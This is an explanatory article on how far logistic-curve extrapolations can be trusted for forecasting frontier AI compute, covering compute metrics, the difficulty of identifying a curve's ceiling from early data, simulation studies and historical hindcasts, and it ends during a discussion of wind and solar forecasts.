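# How reliable are logistic curve extrapolations for forecasting frontier AI compute?

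## What frontier AI compute is and what a logistic curve assumes

Frontier AI compute means the calculations used to train the most advanced AI models and the specialised chips that their developers use. The computing used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold every year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Growth at that pace cannot last for ever, and people who plan power stations, chip factories or AI policy want to know when it will slow and at what level. One common way to forecast this is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially, slows as it nears a fixed ceiling and is symmetric about its midpoint.

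### Three quantities under one name

"AI compute" can mean at least three quantities, which have different units and can change at different rates, though forecasters often write as if they were one.

Training is the process, usually lasting weeks or months, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that compiles many of the public estimates in this field, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may exist, since data on closed models become sparser after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

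A developer's stock is all the chips it can use at a given moment for research, training or inference (running finished models for customers). OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these to roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents the rest, so a list of chip owners looks quite different from a list of chip users.

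The world stock is every AI chip installed anywhere. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI had roughly 10 to 15% of the running compute at that time.

The H100 is the Nvidia processor that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024, and H100-equivalents express a quantity of any other chip as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses chip specifications, and performance in use can differ.

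A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of electrical power. The same chips can have several power figures, depending on whether the analyst counts the chips alone, the chips with their servers and networking (IT power), or the whole building including cooling (facility power). Facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An unlabelled gigawatt figure can therefore be off by a factor of two, in addition to any forecasting error.

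The number of calculations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times the seconds it lasts. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts an H100's speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumes that 40% of it goes to useful work. On those figures, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days. OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, would finish it in little more than a week. A developer's stock can triple while its largest run stays the same size, if the new chips are used for customers or experiments. The run can also grow faster than the stock, if the developer gives it a larger share of its chips or more time.

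Dean's forecast usefully separates the world stock of compute from the leading company's share of it. He expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 and the share to grow 1.5-fold a year, which together give the company growth of about 3.4-fold a year. Forecasting the company's compute from a single curve fitted to the world stock would have missed the growth in its share.

### Why a plateau in power need not be a plateau in calculations

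Suppose an AI data centre reaches 1 GW of IT power and never grows again. Each H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a site filled with H100s holds about 688,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts per processor and does the work of 2.53 H100s. If the owner replaces all the H100s with GB200s, the site holds only 478,000 processors, but they amount to 1.21 million H100-equivalents, so computing capacity rises by 76% with no increase in power.

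Existing sites also show that more power doesn't always mean more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, built for the AI developer Anthropic, has more power, 1,037 megawatts, but only about 818,000 H100-equivalents, because Amazon's own Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent chips.

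Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, while Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025. At the lower rate, calculations per second could still rise a little more than fourfold over five years of flat power, provided that owners kept replacing old chips and efficiency kept improving. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern of rising efficiency, with power up about 9.5-fold over two years and H100-equivalents up about 17-fold, but they are weak evidence because Epoch AI calculated the H100-equivalents from the power figures by assuming a mix of chips.

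Logistic curves in gigawatts and in H100-equivalents are therefore different forecasts, even if they use the same industry data.

### The two growth equations

In exponential growth, the increase is always proportional to what already exists:

y′ = ky

Here y is the quantity, y′ is its rate of increase and k is a constant. The quantity grows by the same factor, exp(k), every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a factor of 2.5 per year for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which means k ≈ 0.92 and a doubling about every nine months.

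Logistic growth has the same engine with a brake on it:

y′ = ky(1 − y/L)

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call the bracket the damping term. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks to zero and growth dies away. The solution is

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

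and three numbers fix it. The growth rate k sets the pace at the start, before the brake has much effect. The ceiling L, in the same units as y, is the level that the curve approaches and never passes. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when growth per year stops rising and starts to fall, and on a logistic curve y is then exactly half of L.

The yearly growth factor falls all the way along the curve. Write g for exp(k), the initial factor, and s for y/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. Next year's level is then this year's multiplied by

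g / (1 + s(g − 1))

With g = 2.5, y grows over the next year by a factor of 2.46 when it is at 1% of the ceiling, 2.17 at 10%, 1.43 at half and 1.06 at 90%. The table below compares an exponential and a logistic that both start at 1 with g = 2.5. The logistic has a ceiling of 1,000, so its inflection point is at about year 7.5.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (L = 1,000) | Logistic's growth over the previous year |
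|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 2.49× |
| 4 | 39 | 38 | 2.44× |
| 5 | 98 | 89 | 2.37× |
| 6 | 244 | 196 | 2.21× |
| 7 | 610 | 379 | 1.93× |
| 8 | 1,526 | 604 | 1.59× |
| 9 | 3,815 | 792 | 1.31× |
| 10 | 9,537 | 905 | 1.14× |

For four years the two columns differ by less than 4%. In year 6 the logistic is about 20% lower, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in most of Epoch AI's chip-sales estimates (roughly 1.5-fold either way). Partly for this reason, early data do not determine L. By year 10 the exponential is more than ten times as high as the logistic.

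If y is the world stock of AI chips, its yearly change is the number of chips installed minus the number retired. In the table's logistic column, that net addition is 225 between years 7 and 8, then 188, then 113, and it keeps falling towards zero. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the world stock therefore predicts that sales of AI chips will peak and then drop until they only replace retired ones. This differs from fitting the curve to yearly sales, which predicts that sales will level off and the stock will keep growing for years, though either forecast could be described as a plateau in AI compute.

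### What a forecaster claims by drawing the curve

A logistic curve is appealing because no physical quantity grows exponentially without end, and AI chips face identifiable limits. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If the top developers came to use most of the world's chips, keeping up fourfold yearly growth in compute would require spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Another limit is the physical bottleneck in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

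The logistic curve is also convenient. It has only three parameters, ordinary software can fit it, and its mechanism, self-reinforcing growth that runs into a limit, is familiar from epidemics, populations and the spread of new products. Sandberg and colleagues criticize forecasting with such curves, but they acknowledge these advantages and add that the curves often fit past data impressively well.

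Anyone who publishes a logistic forecast claims both that growth will slow and that it will do so at a particular level and around a particular date. The limits just described support the first claim without any curve fitting, but the second requires separate evidence about L. If the ceiling in the table is raised from 1,000 to 10,000 and everything else stays the same, growth still slows, but the inflection point moves from about year 7.5 to about year 10 and the final level is ten times higher.

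In some applications, the ceiling L is known in advance. The share of households that own a refrigerator, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster has one fewer parameter to estimate. The world stock of AI chips has no such natural maximum, so forecasters have to estimate L.

The equation also assumes a particular kind of slowdown. The term 1 − y/L makes the proportional growth rate fall linearly as y rises, regardless of price or investment, and the limit L is constant. Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason why a real process should behave this way. The assumption is strong for chips because high demand leads manufacturers to build factories, which raise the limit.

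Other S-shaped growth curves (sigmoids) slow down differently. The Gompertz curve, y = L exp(−α exp(−βt)), reaches its inflection point earlier than the logistic curve, at about 37% of the ceiling, and takes longer to approach the ceiling after that. The Bass curve, from marketing research, divides the buyers of a new product into those who decide for themselves and those who copy earlier buyers.

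### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Fitting a logistic curve means finding the values of k, L and t₀ that make the gaps between the curve and the data as small as possible. When the data run from the slow start to the plateau, they constrain all three values, and the fit can be very good. Sandberg and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of forecasting skill. The data a forecaster lacks are not a random sample of the curve, because they all come from the future, when the slowdown happens. Someone who had only years 0 to 4 of the table, with a little measurement error, could fit either column almost equally well and would then forecast 905 or 9,537 for year 10, depending on the column.

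A hindcast is a fairer test. The analyst fits the model only to the data available up to some past date, then compares its forecast with what followed. The forecast can be far less accurate than a fit to the complete series, even with the same equation and dataset.

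## Mathematics and simulation: what early data say about the ceiling

A poor hindcast can have two causes. The early data may contain too little information to determine the ceiling, or the process may not follow a logistic curve. Simulation can separate the two. An analyst generates points from a known logistic curve, adds noise, hides the later points and fits a logistic curve to the rest. Because the shape is known to be right, any forecast error comes from the data. These errors are large, which can be explained with simple algebra.

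### Where the ceiling enters the data

Because of the damping term 1 − y/L, a series at 5% of its ceiling still grows at 95% of the initial rate k. This small shortfall is the only trace that L leaves in early data. A forecaster who does not know k in advance has to find the shortfall by comparing growth at two levels. If the growth rate is r₁ at level y₁ and r₂ at a higher level y₂, then

L = k(y₂ − y₁) / (r₁ − r₂)

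Early on, r₁ and r₂ are almost equal, so the forecaster divides by a small difference between two imperfect measurements. If noise halves the difference, the estimated ceiling doubles. If noise makes the difference zero or negative, the calculation gives no meaningful ceiling.

The derivatives of the logistic solution, listed in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, show that early data contain much more information about k than about L. The logistic curve tabulated earlier reaches 9% of its ceiling in year 5. A 1% increase in k would raise that year's value by about 4.2%, while a 1% increase in L would raise it by less than 0.1%. By year 12 the curve is at 98% of its ceiling, and the same increase in k would raise the value by about 0.2%, while the increase in L would raise it by about 1%.

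Sandberg and colleagues describe this reversal in terms of Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed data changes when a parameter changes. It also sets a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate. They cite a sigmoid growth model that Daly and colleagues analysed, in which early readings were sensitive to k and largely insensitive to L. After the inflection point, new readings constrained L but did little to constrain k.

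Far below the ceiling, the logistic solution reduces to

y ≈ L exp(−kt₀) × exp(kt)

Early data can determine k and the product L exp(−kt₀), but any pair of L and t₀ that gives the same value of that product fits equally well. A forecaster can double L, move the inflection point later by one doubling time, and leave the early curve unchanged. This is why raising the ceiling tenfold in the earlier table delayed the inflection point by only two and a half years. The same relation makes estimates of the ceiling very sensitive to error. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, point out that an error in the growth rate becomes an exponential error in the ceiling.

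A parameter is identifiable if the data can, even in principle, distinguish between its values. One way to check is a profile likelihood, in which the analyst fixes the ceiling at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time and records how much worse the fit becomes. If the fit hardly worsens, the data cannot distinguish between those ceilings. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) applies this check to a logistic model of biological growth. With 22 readings from the first five days, the growth rate was identifiable but the maximum size (the ceiling) was not. Readings through day 21 gave noticeably more information.

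### Three readings and a 3% error

With exact readings the difficulty would vanish. A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact readings determine it. The reciprocal of y follows a simple rule, 1/y = 1/L + C exp(−kt), where C is a constant. The gap between 1/y and 1/L therefore shrinks by the same factor at every equal step in time. For three equally spaced readings a, b and c, this means that

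(1/b − 1/L)² = (1/a − 1/L)(1/c − 1/L)

and solving for L gives

L = (b²(a + c) − 2abc) / (b² − ac)

Equally spaced readings of 10, 22 and 46 give a logistic ceiling of 286. If the true last value is 46, measuring it 3% too low gives a ceiling of about 180, and measuring it 3% too high gives about 679. A last reading of 48.4, about 5% too high, makes the readings fit a pure exponential, which has no ceiling. Any higher reading makes the formula give a negative number.

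The table repeats the calculation further along the same curve.

| Readings | Last reading as a share of the ceiling | L if the last reading is 3% too low | L if it is exact | L if it is 3% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 22, 46 | 16% | 180 | 286 | 679 |
| 46, 87.5, 144 | 50% | 241 | 286 | 352 |
| 144, 200, 241 | 84% | 260 | 286 | 327 |

The top row goes wrong because its growth factor barely falls. The readings 10, 22 and 46 grow first by a factor of 2.20 and then by 2.09. That drop of 0.11 is the only evidence for a ceiling, and a 3% error in the last reading changes the second factor by 0.06, more than half of the drop. In the bottom row the factors are 1.39 and 1.21, and the same error changes the second factor by only a fifth of the drop.

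Errors in estimates of AI compute are much larger than 3%. If every estimate is 20% too high, the formula gives a ceiling that is 20% too high, which is tolerable. Errors that vary from year to year are more harmful because they change the apparent slowdown. Overestimating only the newest chips would introduce such an error at the end of the series, where it does the most harm.

Faranda and colleagues tested how much the latest count affects curves fitted to real epidemic data from early 2020. They made 100 versions of the data for each of the United Kingdom, France and Italy, replacing only the latest count with a random value drawn with a standard deviation of 20% of the original. The United Kingdom was still in the exponential phase, and its fitted curves scattered too widely to give any useful information about the course of the epidemic. The scatter was smaller for Italy, where the epidemic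 was more mature. Changing the first count or a middle one in the same way made very little difference.

Their fits to the French data also show why a forecaster might miss the problem. R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, was above 0.99 for every fit. The confidence intervals were no wider than the plotted lines, yet the forecasts shifted when the researchers dropped the most recent days. Such an interval describes how well the curve fits the existing points, and it can be very narrow while the ceiling remains almost unknown.

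### Fits to simulated curves

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) planned to fit a logistic curve to simulated data 1,000 times and report the range of estimated ceilings. He took a curve with k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0, picked 16 random times between −5 and −2, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The software stopped after 800 evaluations without finding a best set of parameters, and it failed again when he extended the data to the inflection point. With data up to time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the fits worked and the estimated ceilings ran from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to time 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they ran from 0.90 to 1.18.

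This test is harsher than the AI case in one respect, because Cook's noise has the same absolute size everywhere. At time −5, it is about seven times as large as the quantity he is measuring. Errors in compute estimates tend to be proportional to the quantity, and Sandberg and colleagues note that proportional noise does less harm to estimates of the growth rate. A failure to converge also depends partly on the software's settings. But a reader of Cook's post ran a Bayesian version, which always produces an answer, with 10,000 points in the left tail. It estimated the growth rate well, with a 90% interval of 0.91 to 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly identified. This supports the algebra, in which a higher ceiling and a later inflection point can offset each other however many early data points there are.

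The timing of readings therefore matters more than their number. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* reports a test that used 30 simulated readings each time and varied only their timing. The readings were simulated from a curve of coral regrowing over a reef, with a ceiling of about 80% of the area. Readings from early and middle times gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, even though the middle ones came after the inflection point. The estimate was better when some of the 30 came from late in the regrowth. The earliest readings, taken far below the ceiling, may have contributed nothing to the estimate.

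Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran a much larger study to find out how much of a curve a forecaster needs. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) describes how they generated points from logistic curves under a variety of conditions, added random noise and fitted a curve to each set, some 35,000 times. They fitted each curve by minimising chi-squared, a sum of squared gaps between curve and data that gives more weight to the more certain points. From the results they built look-up tables that give the expected error on each of the three parameters, with a confidence level, for a given noise level and length of history.

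*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) summarises the tables in a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same 20% error with 95% confidence and puts the number of fits at 40,000. The original 90% is the more cautious figure to use.

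The rule gives some support to forecasts made in the second half of a curve, but none to earlier ones. When the simulated fits used only the first 20% of a curve, those with lower growth rates tended to have higher ceilings. Debecker and Modis report that a fitted growth rate 10% lower could go with a ceiling up to twice as high.

### Why the turning point keeps landing on today

Early fits also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an agent-based model, a program that follows individual people as they infect one another. At successive dates, they fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases so far. Until the true inflection point, at about day 20, the estimated one stayed close to the day of the forecast, so each new forecaster would have concluded that the slowdown was just beginning. The estimated final number of cases was also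 unstable.

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling L, so an inflection point at the current level y implies a ceiling of 2y. The researchers found that early estimates of L tend towards 2y, and they offer a reason why this guess isn't absurd. A forecaster who knows only that the ceiling is above y, and who has no preferred scale, can reasonably assign a probability of y/x to the ceiling being higher than any given level x above y. The median of that distribution is 2y. An estimate near 2y may therefore reflect ignorance about the ceiling, even when a fitting program reports it to several decimal places.

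Modis, who has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical series, adds that fitting programs generally flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. Noise strengthens this tendency. To correct for it, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting the recent points heavily. *Interpreting, analysing and modelling COVID-19 mortality data* similarly uses the highest of three logistic-type forecasts as its medium scenario. It warns that even this forecast could be far too low, and takes its pessimistic scenario from a growth model with no ceiling.

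Early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling, but not always. In Cook's fits with data up to time 2, the worst overestimate was 70% and the worst underestimate only 17%. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of L as a lower bound if the brake on growth strengthens steadily or at an increasing pace as y rises, and as an upper bound if the brake is already strong while y is small. Choosing between these readings requires knowledge of the growth process that the fit cannot provide.

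Generating noisy points from a logistic curve and refitting after each new point reproduces the drift. During the exponential phase the best fit swings widely, and with enough noise it can still be wrong along the nearly straight middle of the curve. It settles when the data start to level off. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a paper on the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, reports that its estimates of the final size converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

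The drift also weakens the rule of thumb that half a curve is enough, because nobody can know that the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. Modis's 2007 wording refers to half of the fitted curve, so any fit that places the ceiling at twice the latest reading will appear to satisfy the condition. A forecaster whose fit shows AI compute just reaching its midpoint should therefore look for evidence of a slowdown that does not come from the fit, such as a fall in the growth rate too large to be measurement error.

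### When the curve is a different sigmoid

The simulations of Cook and of Debecker and Modis were generous to the forecaster, because the data really did come from the equation used in the fit. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a broader family,

y′ = k H(y) y

where the damping function H falls from 1 to 0 as y rises from zero to L. In the logistic case H(y) is the straight line 1 − y/L, and small departures from that line have large effects on what early data can reveal.

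Their clearest example is H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. While y is below half the ceiling L, H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls linearly and reaches 0 at L. They plot these curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, all with the same starting value. The four curves are identical below 0.25, so even infinitely many noise-free readings from that range would not be enough to distinguish a ceiling of 0.5 from a ceiling of 5.

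More accurate readings would have helped in the three-reading example, where the data held faint information about L, but they would not help with the piecewise brake, where the early data hold none. A supply chain could behave in roughly this way. Suppose chipmakers can meet growing AI orders by diverting capacity from phones and PCs, and growth slows only when little capacity remains to divert. Sales figures from the years of diversion would contain no sign of the limit.

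Another of their simulations produces the same effect without an artificial formula. Two epidemics each spread through a population made up of group A (10%) and group B (90%). In the first, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the second, 10% of group A and nobody in group B is immune, but people in group B take ten days to become infectious. The case counts are indistinguishable until about day 18 and then diverge strongly. Given these immunity levels, at most 25% of the population could catch the disease in the first epidemic and 99% in the second. Someone forecasting from the case counts on day 17 should have made the same forecast for both, and it would have been badly wrong for at least one.

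Even data that reach the inflection point may not be enough to determine the ceiling. The paper plots a set of curves that are identical up to an inflection point at a level of 0.5 and then slow down at different rates. Their formulas imply ceilings from 1 down to about 0.67. A logistic forecaster would double the level at the inflection point and estimate a ceiling of 1 for every curve, but doubling is valid only if the forecaster already knows that the curve is symmetric.

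A forecaster therefore cannot make up for weak data by choosing a family of curves with few parameters. The logistic equation will always give some value of L once the noise is small enough, but if the early data do not contain the information needed to determine L, that value comes from the choice of equation. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty". They also cite work by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit are a poor guide to which model produced the data.

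### What makes an early fit usable

Sandberg and colleagues mention the simplest remedy, which is not to use sigmoid fits for forecasting at all, and set it aside as too pure for practical purposes, since businesses and governments have to act before the evidence is conclusive. Their main advice is to bring in knowledge from outside the series. The most valuable piece of outside knowledge is the ceiling itself. If L is available independently, the remaining algebra is easy, because one reading y at time t and a growth rate k give the inflection date directly:

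t₀ = t + ln(L/y − 1) / k

If k = 0.92 and a series has reached 5% of its ceiling, the inflection point is about 3.2 years away. If the true ceiling is twice as high, it is about 4.0 years away, and if the ceiling is half as high, about 2.4 years. A factor-of-two error in either direction therefore moves the date by about nine months. The strongest argument for logistic forecasts of AI compute is that, if the curve is logistic, an engineering estimate of chipmaking capacity that is right to within a factor of two would predict the date of the slowdown fairly well. The eventual amount of compute would still be uncertain by the same factor of two.

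*Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* fits an exponential and a logistic curve to the growth in the number of electric cars, with the logistic ceiling set in advance at about 1.18 billion cars worldwide. Both curves have a growth rate of 0.56 a year, and their adjusted R² values are 0.79 and 0.80. In Europe, both curves have a growth rate of 0.51 and an adjusted R² of 0.98. The preset ceiling puts the logistic curve's inflection point late in 2029, but the car data provide little evidence about whether that ceiling is right. A forecast made this way is conditional on its ceiling, so its reliability depends almost entirely on the evidence for that ceiling.

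Sandberg and colleagues take the same view of a rule of thumb from the COVID-19 literature that predictions become reliable once y exceeds a third of L. They would trust it only when L comes from independent evidence, because a fitted L that is too low makes the series look further along than it is. Independent knowledge of the turning point's date can substitute for knowledge of the ceiling. The Zika study argued that the outbreak would probably turn before May 2016, because mosquitoes become scarce from that month, and found that its estimates of the final size became more accurate as the assumed turning point approached the true one.

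A forecaster with only a rough idea of the ceiling can express it as a prior, a probability distribution over L that the data then update. Sandberg and colleagues tried this on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, using five noisy readings from before the inflection point and a uniform prior between 0 and 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of L was 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) when k was unknown and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) when they supplied the true k.

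They conclude that knowing the growth rate k helps, and on average the estimate does move closer to the truth. The gain for a single forecast is less clear, because if the standard deviations describe the spread between runs, the typical error was about 0.18 without k and 0.19 with it. The design also makes both versions look more accurate, since the prior is uniform between 0 and 2 and its mean of 1 is the true ceiling. Even completely uninformative data would have returned the right answer. For AI compute, where plausible ceilings may differ by a factor of ten, an early forecast with a prior will mostly reflect the prior. That is acceptable if the forecaster says so and gives reasons for the prior.

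The remaining defence is to report an interval for the ceiling, L, that reflects the uncertainty in the data. Early data can provide a lower limit on L, but usually not an upper one. Suppose that a forecaster knows k and can establish that the growth rate has fallen by no more than 20% since the start. On a logistic curve, y/L is then at most 0.2, so the ceiling is at least five times the present level. In the three-reading example, an error of 3% either way allows any ceiling from about 180 to 679, and an error of about 5% removes the upper limit. The readings therefore support a claim of "at least 180, and possibly no ceiling in sight", which is much weaker than "286" but can still help a planner who wants to know whether growth is likely to stop next year.

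Laboratory scientists can avoid the problem of inferring a ceiling from early data by measuring the plateau directly. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (Navabi and Takoudis, 2026) describes a method for learning how a response, such as the amount of gas that a surface adsorbs, levels off as the input increases. The method always includes a measurement at the largest input, so it does not have to assume a plateau. It recovers several differently shaped curves from 20 measurements each. Forecasters who extrapolate over time cannot do the same, because they cannot measure future values.

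Modis takes a stronger position than any of these remedies. He regards logistic growth as a natural law that applies when something can multiply and competes for a limited resource. He argues that a niche never remains partly filled under natural circumstances, by which he means the kinds of event that already occurred during the period covered by the data. In his view, a forecaster needs either good reason to believe that these conditions hold or data that already follow a large section of the curve. He admits that he has seen later data invalidate excellent fits.

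AI chips meet part of his condition, since they compete for factories, electricity and investment. It is much more doubtful that the niche has a fixed size, since buyers are paying suppliers to enlarge it. Simulations can't settle this, because the analyst writes the ceiling and the damping function into the program. Their results measure how far wrong a forecaster would be if the world followed that program. Forecasts from data before the inflection point are often off by a factor of two or more, even with the right equation and small errors in the data. Evidence on whether chip production follows the equation has to come from factories, prices and investment.

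## Growth-curve forecasts tested across many past series

Hindcasts on historical series show how growth curves perform on real technologies, which simulations cannot do. There are fewer of these tests than the method's popularity would suggest. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-extrapolation studies, counts 72 uses of forecasting methods. Sigmoids were used 16 times, more than any other single method, and exponential growth nine times. Random walks, a very simple benchmark that projects recent average growth from the latest value, were used four times.

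### Competitions between growth curves

The best result for the plain logistic curve comes from telephone data. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 growth-curve models on 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and forecast the next 10 or 11 years. They scored the forecasts by root mean square error, which penalises large misses heavily, and mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of the true value. The simple logistic, the Gompertz curve and a variant called the local logistic significantly outperformed models such as the extended logistic. Extra parameters let a model fit past data more closely, but they did not improve the forecasts in this test.

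All 17 models tested were growth curves, so the test helps a forecaster choose between curves but doesn't show whether an exponential or a random walk would have been more accurate than all of them. Telephones were also a favourable case, because the series were long and the number of telephones a population can use has a rough natural limit.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, studied how to choose a model in advance. They sorted 29 models into three classes by the timing of the inflection point, then tested whether fit and stability could identify the right model in simulated data. They could identify a class more easily than a single best model. However, models within a class can still differ, and choosing the wrong class can cause large errors. For example, a series that reaches its inflection point at 10 units has a ceiling of 20 if it is logistic and about 27 if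 it is a Gompertz curve.

Meade and Islam responded by averaging the forecasts of several models, and the averages tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts. Averaging protects against choosing the wrong curve shape, but it helps much less when every model underestimates the ceiling.

### Growth curves against simpler forecasts

Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found no earlier work that directly compared S-curves with other ways of forecasting technology, so they ran a comparison in *Beyond S-curves*. As a proxy for technological activity, they used the number of papers uploaded each month to an online preprint archive in 148 subject areas. They made two three-year forecasts for each series, one from the first third of the data and one from the first two-thirds. The main alternative to S-curves was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts each value from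 recent values and recent errors.

Across all these forecasts, the median MAPE was 36% for the S-curve and 38% for ARIMA. The mean was 985% for the S-curve and 50% for ARIMA, because a few S-curve forecasts had very large errors. The researchers then trained a neural network on many series at once and compared all three methods on a small set of subject areas left out of the training.

| Data used for the fit | S-curve: median / mean error | ARIMA: median / mean error | Neural network: median / mean error |
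|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the series | 43% / 5,876% | 52% / 60% | 32% / 43% |
| First two-thirds | 23% / 35% | 27% / 50% | 25% / 39% |

The enormous errors came from series that were still flat. Every S-curve includes a period of rapid growth, so when the data contained none, the fitting program placed one at the end of the observed data, and the forecasts were far too high. AI compute is unlikely to produce this error because it has been growing fast for years, but these cases show that a forecast can reflect the shape of the chosen curve rather than the data.

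Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over the S-curve. Their results support this for young series, where forecasts can be absurd. On the longer series, the S-curve had the lowest errors of the three methods, but the margins and the sample were small.

*The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo, 2018) also found the logistic most accurate, in a test that held out the years 2007 to 2014 from a count of the world's particle accelerators. The mean absolute percentage error was 12% for the logistic, 16% for an exponential and 25% for a straight line. However, the paper did not estimate the logistic's ceiling but assumed that the 2014 count was 60% of it, so the forecast used information from the end of the test period. Even without this problem, a four-point lead over the exponential on one series would be weak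 evidence.

### Hindcasts of wind and solar power

Solar power is a closer match for AI compute, because its worldwide growth is still accelerating. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues fitted curves to global data up to 2015 and compared the forecasts with what happened by 2023. They also tested their own model, PROLONG, which simulates thousands of virtual worlds where countries adopt a technology at different times. The model uses these simulations to estimate how early national growth relates to later global growth, then applies that relation to real national data.

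| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |
| Logistic fit | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential fit | 13% | 12% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |

The logistic forecasts were too low and the exponential ones too high. For wind, the logistic was clearly closer. For solar, the logistic was closer in percentage points, missing by 3.8 while the exponential missed by 6.7. But the exponential was closer proportionally, at 2.3 times too high compared with 3.5 times too low for the logistic. Proportional error seems the better measure for a quantity that multiplies every few years, which favors the exponential for solar.

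The geometric mean of the two forecasts (the square root of their product) would have been 8.1% for wind and 4.2% for solar, nearly as accurate as PROLONG. This calculation was made in hindsight and covers only two cases, but it is consistent with Meade and Islam's experience with averages.

Jakhmola and colleagues repeated the exercise at horizons from one to 30 years. The two simple curves often had symmetric percentage errors above 1.0, meaning they missed by more than a factor of about three, and their bias grew with the horizon. PROLONG's errors usually stayed below 0.5, and it also beat the simple curves on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones. The comparison slightly favors PROLONG because the researchers kept whichever version had done best in hindcasts for each technology. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner,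 Way and colleagues criticize the field in general for overfitting and biased data selection.

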